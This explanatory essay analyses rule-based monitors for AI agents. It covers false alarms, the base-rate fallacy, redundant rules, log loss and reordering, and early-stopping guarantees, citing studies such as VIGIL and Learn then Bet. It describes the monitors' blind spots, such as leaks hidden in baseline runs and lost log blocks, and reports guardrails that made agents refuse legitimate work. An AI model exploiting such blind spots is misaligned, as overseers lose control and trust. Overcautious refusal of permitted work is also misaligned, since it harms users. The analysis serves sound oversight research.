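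Overlapping rules also help when part of the log fails. Suppose an update stops the log from recording tests. The rule "after an edit, tests follow" will raise an alert on every run with an edit, and "after tests, a commit follows" will never raise one. The redundant rule, "after an edit, a commit follows", still works. Similarly, an agent's own log and a company firewall may both record outbound connections. The two records may agree on every run for months, but merging them would make any later disagreement undetectable. Hè and colleagues argue that checking more independent invariants makes faults in a network easier to locate. A rule that only rewords another doesn't help in this way, because it depends on the same records.

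Keeping an implied rule can also lead to earlier alerts. "Whenever the agent deletes a database, it restores a backup" and "the agent never restores a backup" together imply "the agent never deletes a database". If the program removes the implied rule and the monitor checks the other two separately, a deletion won't trigger an alert until the run ends, whereas the implied rule would trigger one immediately. A monitor that uses the combined automaton would also catch the deletion at once, because nothing the agent does next could satisfy both rules.

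Sometimes a person prefers one of two nearly equivalent rules because of information the program doesn't have. Webb gives the example of two medical tests that predict a condition almost equally well, where the user would want the cheaper or less invasive one. An overseer might prefer a rule that doesn't require reading confidential prompts.

These reasons don't apply to a rule that no run can break, or to the Monday rule once the general rule is on the list, so a program can safely delete both. For the other overlapping rules, a company can show reviewers one rule per group while the monitor keeps any that use different records or raise earlier alerts. The company should finalize the groups before testing, because restatements distort the false discovery rate.

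## How do false and redundant rules harm monitoring?

One false rule rarely does much damage, but a monitor that enforces a long list of rules raises an alert whenever a run breaks any of them. If a search accepts 2,000 rules at a false discovery rate of 5%, about 100 of them may be false.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose each of those 100 false rules raises an alert on 0.5% of harmless runs, independently of the others. The share of harmless runs that set off at least one alert is

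1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.394

or about 39%. If the agent completes 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor catches all 10, it also flags about 3,938 of the 9,990 harmless runs. Only about 1 alarm in 400 is right, counting one alarm per flagged run.

The result depends on how often the false rules' conditions occur. The condition of Rule 3, the fluke about a rare command, occurs in about 0.1% of runs. A hundred independent rules like it would flag about 10% of harmless runs, and about 1 alarm in 100 would be right.

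Even after most of the false rules are deleted, most alarms can still be false. If 99 of the original 100 are removed, the last one still flags about 50 harmless runs a day, so only 1 alarm in 6 is right. True rules can cause even more false alarms. For example, the agent lists the project folder in 99% of runs, and if a monitor enforces that habit, that rule alone produces about 100 false alarms a day.

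### Why rare misconduct makes it worse

Most alarms are false in this example because harmful runs are so rare. The probability that a flagged run is harmful is

P(harmful | alarm) = h × d ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of harmful runs, d the share of them that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless runs that it flags. Here h is 0.001, d is 1 and f is 0.394, which gives 0.0025. People who see that a monitor catches every harmful run tend to overlook h and overestimate this probability, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

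In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. He concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how well such a program can perform. In the agent example, the monitor already catches everything, so only a lower f can improve its performance.

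For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 10 harmless runs a day, or 0.1% of them. Each of the 100 false rules could then fire on at most about 1 harmless run in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that a single rule fires that rarely, a company would need about 300,000 harmless runs without an alert from it.

### Overlapping rules

False rules seldom fire independently, because many describe the same coincidence and others fire together on long or unusual runs. The table shows what happens if the 100 rules are ten groups of ten copies, or 100 copies of one rule.

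| Harmless runs flagged per day | 100 independent rules | Ten groups of ten copies | 100 copies of one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any rule fires | 3,938 | 488 | 50 |
| Alarm only if at least four rules fire | 17 | 488 | 50 |

If the monitor raises at most one alarm per run, overlap between rules reduces the number of false alarms. If all 10 harmful runs are still caught, about 1 alarm in 50 is correct when the rules form ten groups of copies, and about 1 in 6 when they form a single group. But if every rule sends its own alert, the reviewer receives about 5,000 false alerts a day in all three cases. When all 100 rules are copies, these alerts arrive in 50 bursts of 100. The same kind of legitimate work may also set off the alarm every day, so nearly all the false alarms could fall on one team.

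Overlap between rules does the most damage when a company treats their agreement as evidence. Requiring four rules to fire nearly eliminates false alarms if the rules are independent, but has no effect if they come in groups of ten that fire together. The requirement also lets through any harmful run that breaks only one, two or three rules.

A monitor that combines rules into a risk score can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rule fires 20 times as often in harmful runs as in harmless ones. When it fires, the probability that a run is harmful rises from 0.1% to about 2%. If the list contains three versions of the rule and the monitor multiplies their evidence as though they were independent, the score rises to 89%. These calculations don't show how often this happens in monitors for agents.

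### Reviewers' time and trust

Reviewing 3,938 false alarms a day at ten minutes each would take 656 hours, the work of about 82 full-time reviewers. A company would leave most of them unread. A University of Texas lecture, *Intrusion Detection*, warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system. This is plausible, but the lecture argues it without measuring how reviewers behave.

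When intruders are rare, acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes "waiting-time policies", which resemble later methods that wait for more evidence before responding.

### Blocked work

Researchers have measured how often monitors obstruct legitimate agent work, though mostly with rules that did not come from a statistical search. In Dai and Wang's experiment with guardrails built from failures, for example, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs.

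*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four monitors on 80 harmless and 72 violating runs. The paper's own monitor, also called VIGIL, uses a language model to translate the written specifications of an agent's skills into rules, then checks the rules with a logic solver. AgentSpec checks each action as the agent proposes it, and Progent permits only the tool calls on a list. The fourth monitor is a language model that reads the whole run. The last column applies each monitor's error rates to a day with 10 harmful runs in 10,000.

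| Monitor | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) | Violations missed (of 72) | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 8 | 3 | 1 in 105 |
| Language-model judge | 5 | 24 | 1 in 95 |
| AgentSpec | 12 | 38 | 1 in 318 |
| Progent | 47 | 32 | 1 in 1,057 |

On the test set, 90% of VIGIL's alarms were right, but nearly half of the runs in that set contained a violation. In a separate test on 216 runs with published skills, Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of 44 alarms. Violations were common there too, in at least 16% of runs. A company whose agents seldom misbehave should expect a much lower share of its alarms to be right.

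All of Progent's false alarms were safe calls that nobody had put on the list. One of VIGIL's false alarms came from a specification that restricted bulk calendar changes. The translation dropped "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent that moved a single appointment. A mined rule could also lack this qualifier if every calendar change in the recorded runs was a bulk change.

### Misconduct that looks normal

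False rules can also make a monitor miss misconduct. Suppose a company learns what is normal from 1,000 runs it believes to be harmless, but in one of them the agent sent customer data to an outside server. A monitor that accepts every sequence of tool calls it has seen before will accept the same leak again. TraceAegis has a structural check of this kind, but Liu and colleagues generated its normal runs themselves, so their experiment does not measure the risk from hidden misconduct.

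Rules that excuse apparent violations carry a more direct risk. When Gu and colleagues added such mined rules to StepSafe, the share of unsafe runs that it missed or caught too late rose by about one percentage point. The researchers did not trace this increase to particular false rules.

A long list can also make the rules that matter harder to find. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TellOnce* with rules that a program derived from users' corrections to coding agents. A language model chose which rules applied to each of 16 held-out tasks, and the researchers repeated the test with the rules in three random orders.

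| Rules in the library | Relevant rules selected (recall) | Selected rules that were relevant (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 93.3% | 84.8% |
| 497 | 80.0% | 70.2% |

The program missed one in five relevant rules with the larger library, compared with one in fifteen with the smaller one. Adding true rules can also cause this, so deleting only the false ones might not prevent it. A monitor that checks every rule on every run avoids the problem but raises more false alarms.

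Not everything deteriorated as the library grew. When a user corrected an existing rule, the program still made the right kind of update in 13 to 15 of 16 cases, even with 497 rules. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, irrelevant rules did little harm in a small library. Agents followed 55.0% of the applicable preferences when they received all 29 rules and 54.0% when they received only the relevant ones. The study's evidence on the effect of library size covers a roughly tenfold range but few tasks.

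### Mined rules in network monitoring

The most detailed measurements of mined rules inside a monitor come from network traffic, not agents. Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, studied 757,932 internet packets recorded by 21 receivers on four continents. Their rules link events in time, for instance "a packet with a Routing header follows a packet with a Destination Options header within four seconds". (A header is a block of delivery information attached to a packet.)

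They score a rule mainly by its coverage, the share of consequences that have a matching condition in the time window before them. Confidence, by contrast, is the share of conditions that are followed by a matching consequence.

#### Merging logs

The rule about Routing headers had 11.6% coverage overall, ranging from 2.6% to 22.0% across receivers. When the researchers merged the 21 recordings into one, its coverage rose to 91.6%. Each receiver had started its clock at zero, so a four-second window at one receiver now also contained packets that receivers on other continents had recorded, possibly hours earlier or later. If each of the 21 recordings had an 11.6% chance of supplying a match, at least one would do so 93% of the time, which is close to the measured 91.6%.

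Shifting the recordings so that they no longer overlapped in time brought the coverage back to 11.6%. The researchers also show that merging is unnecessary for rules whose events all occur at one receiver. Each receiver can search its own recording and send its candidate rules to a central program. The program then collects from every receiver the number of consequences it recorded and the number each rule covers, and adds up the counts. This gives exactly the same coverage as a correct merge, as long as no time window could reach from one recording into another. They estimate that this took 1,658 times less data than sending the recordings.

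A company could make the same mistake with agents. If it merged the logs of 21 agents that each count seconds from their own start, a search could find that one agent's file edits "follow" another agent's test failures. Every match would appear in the merged log, and the rule would also pass a test on held-out logs merged the same way.

#### Window gain and the shuffle test

A mined rule may also include a time window that it doesn't need, which is another form of redundancy. Kekatos and colleagues test for this by setting the window to zero, so that the condition and the consequence must hold in the same event. The difference in coverage is the window gain:

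window gain = coverage of the rule − coverage of its same-event version

If the gain is at most one percentage point, the monitor can check single events and needs no memory of earlier ones.

The shuffle test measures whether the order of events matters. It randomly reassigns the events to the existing timestamps without changing the attributes inside each event. The shuffle gap is the original coverage minus the average coverage after shuffling. A negative gap means that shuffling created matches.

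| Rule | Window gain (points) | Shuffle gap (points) | Keep the window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized payload, then a Fragment header | 0.0 | 0.0 | No |
| Hop limit condition, then a Fragment header | 78.4 | −0.3 | Yes |
| Destination Options header, then a Routing header | 15.6 | −83.9 | Yes |

The rule about hop limits shows why the two tests must be kept separate. Timing matters to this rule, since removing its window would lower coverage by 78 points, yet its shuffle gap is indistinguishable from zero. The gap is that small because packets that meet the rule's condition are so common that nearly every window contains one, whatever order the packets are in. A coding agent that reads files constantly would produce many rules like this.

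The decisions also depended on how much data was used. Decisions based on several receivers together remained valid on other receivers and in the other half of the recording time, but those based on single receivers did not, and two rules would have lost windows they needed.

#### Reordered events

The researchers tested how timing errors affect alarms on 200,000 labelled records of industrial network traffic, 7.2% of them attacks. They shifted each timestamp at random by up to 120 seconds and re-sorted the events. Two of their three rules already fired at every opportunity, so they also tested versions of the data with 98% of the other events removed.

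One rule fires on traffic with packet loss if high-rate traffic occurred in the previous ten seconds. In the thinned data, the shifts added 8,522 false alarms (a 34% increase) and changed the number of correct alarms by less than 0.03%. The false share of the rule's alarms rose from 68.7% to 74.6%. The paper calls this share a "false discovery rate", but it is the share of alarms that are false, not the share of rules. Another rule, which fires on large transfers after very short ones, gained 286 correct alarms and lost 18 false ones, so its false share fell from 22.8% to 20.1%.

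Shifts of up to one second reduced the first rule's false alarms by 5%, and only much larger shifts increased them. A company that tested only small delays would have concluded that disorder was harmless or even useful.

These shifts were artificial. When the researchers tested two real message brokers (the programs that carry events to a monitor), every message arrived in order and delays varied by less than 28 milliseconds. But they ran the brokers on one computer with one sender, so a larger system might behave differently.

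Lost events turned out to be the greater danger in that test. If a rule needs one particular event and any one of m interchangeable earlier events, and each event is lost independently with probability p, the monitor still detects the pattern with probability

(1 − p) × (1 − p^m)

If a log loses 30% of its events at random, a rule that needs both an earlier event and a final one still has a 49% chance of detecting a case when only one earlier event would do, and a 70% chance when any of five would. But an overloaded broker discarded a whole block of old events without reporting an error. When the researchers applied that loss to the packet data, keeping a quarter of the earlier events and all the final ones, two rules made 23% to 51% of their original detections, compared with 98% to 99% when the same share of events survived at random. An agent's monitor could miss a theft in the same way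 if the log lost the first three quarters of a run.

### Controlling alarms instead of rules

If alarms cause the harm, a company could limit them directly and worry less about each rule. Learn then Bet, the method of Chen and colleagues, does this for agents that may be failing at their task. It allows rules that often fire on successful runs and stops a run only after enough evidence accumulates.

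The method starts from 5,356 predicates about the steps of a run, such as "the last three tool calls failed". A rule joins some of them with AND, and the monitor joins the rules with OR, so it fires at a step if every predicate in at least one rule holds. The method then searches for the set of rules that best separates successful runs from failed ones by the share of steps at which the monitor fires.

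In their experiment, the search could disregard the worst 10% of successful training runs and 60% of failed ones. From step 50 onwards, the chosen monitor had always fired at no more than 68% of the steps so far in the remaining successes, and at no less than 88% in the remaining failures. The researchers set a reference level p halfway between these limits, at 0.78.

#### The betting formula

The evidence after t steps is

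E_t = product over steps s = 1 to t of e^(λ × X_s) ÷ (1 − p + p × e^λ)

where X_s is 1 if the monitor fires at step s and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the bet, here about 0.328. As with an e-value, E_t is like a gambler's balance that starts at $1, and the bet is that the monitor will fire at more than 78% of steps. Each step at which it fires multiplies the balance by 1.065, and each quiet step multiplies it by 0.768, so one quiet step cancels about four firing ones.

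The program stops the run if the balance reaches 1/α (100 when α = 0.01) between steps 50 and 500. Even if the monitor fires at every step, the balance does not pass 100 until step 73, so no run can stop earlier.

This design removes one harm of redundant rules. If two rules always fire together, X_s is still 1, so the second rule adds no evidence.

#### What the guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues prove limits on unnecessary stops and on missed failures under two assumptions.

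Exchangeability means that, among successful runs and among failed runs separately, shuffling the old and new runs would not change their joint probability. The runs may depend on each other, but new ones must not differ systematically from old ones. An update to the agent can break this assumption.

Stability is a property of the learning procedure. Suppose one monitor is learned without a certain run, and another is learned after some training runs are exchanged for others of the same class. For nearly every successful run, the highest average firing rate expected during the run must be almost the same under both monitors. For failed runs, the lowest must be almost the same. The two monitors may have completely different rules, so stability does not show that any rule is true.

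The guarantee can be weak when there are few runs. The experiment had 34 successful training runs. Under the paper's simplified bound, at 90% confidence, the monitor could still stop up to about a third of successful runs, even with perfect stability.

#### Results on coding tasks

The researchers tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, with a coding agent based on the small model Ministral 3 8B. They learned the monitor from 180 runs and tested it on the other 120.

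| | Would have succeeded | Would have failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| Allowed to finish | 19 | 69 | 88 |
| Total | 22 | 98 | 120 |

The monitor stopped 13.64% of the successful runs and 29.59% of the failed runs, and saved 34.46% of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Among the runs that finished, the success rate rose from 18.33% to 21.59%, but the number of successes fell from 22 to 19.

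With only 22 successful runs, the true rate of unnecessary stops could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The monitor's ability to choose the right runs to stop is also uncertain, because most runs failed and stopping 32 of the 120 at random would have left at least as many successful runs uninterrupted about 10% of the time. The monitor saves a substantial number of tokens, but a simple step limit would also save some, and the reported results only include a comparison with no early stopping.

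### When one of the rules is false

One of the learned monitor's seven rules looks suspicious. It requires that fewer than 32 repeated failed actions had occurred as of two steps ago, and that the agent repeated fewer than two actions in its first 50 steps. An agent that hardly ever repeats itself meets both conditions from the start, so the monitor fires at every step and stops the run at step 73, even if the agent is making good progress. The search may have kept the rule because long runs usually fail, but the rule is a poor reason to stop a run like this.

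This rule contributed to one of the three unnecessary stops. The agent had to make a web framework give all uploaded files the same access permissions. It changed the setting at step 19, and a test at step 28 showed the right permissions, though the test script then crashed while cleaning up. The monitor still stopped the run at step 73. In one of the correct stops, an agent kept trying to edit text that it could not find in the file. The monitor had fired at every step in both runs, so their evidence was identical throughout, and a reviewer who saw only the score could not have told them apart.

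Another rule requires at least two tool errors in the first 20 steps. Whether a run meets that condition can't change after step 20, so two early errors can help raise the balance at every later step. The guarantee allows for such dependence between steps, but a steadily rising balance may look to a reviewer like a growing number of problems.

Limiting the overall rate of unnecessary stops also doesn't protect every type of task. If the limit is 5% and deployments make up 4% of successful runs, a false rule about deployments could stop all of them without exceeding the limit. A company could set a separate limit for each type of task, but it would need enough successful runs of each type.

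The low base rate of harmful runs is a problem for this method too. If 10 of 10,000 daily runs were harmful, and the error rates matched those from the coding test, the monitor would stop about 1,362 harmless runs and 3 harmful ones a day. Failed coding tasks are also very different from deliberate misconduct, which may take only one step. An agent that leaks a password at step 12 has done the damage long before the evidence could reach 100.

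A company that uses this kind of control therefore still has reason to examine the rules. It could remove one rule at a time, reset the reference level and compare the monitors on new runs. Long, successful runs would be the most informative for the rule about agents that rarely repeat themselves, but the SWE-bench Lite experiment had few successful runs of any length.
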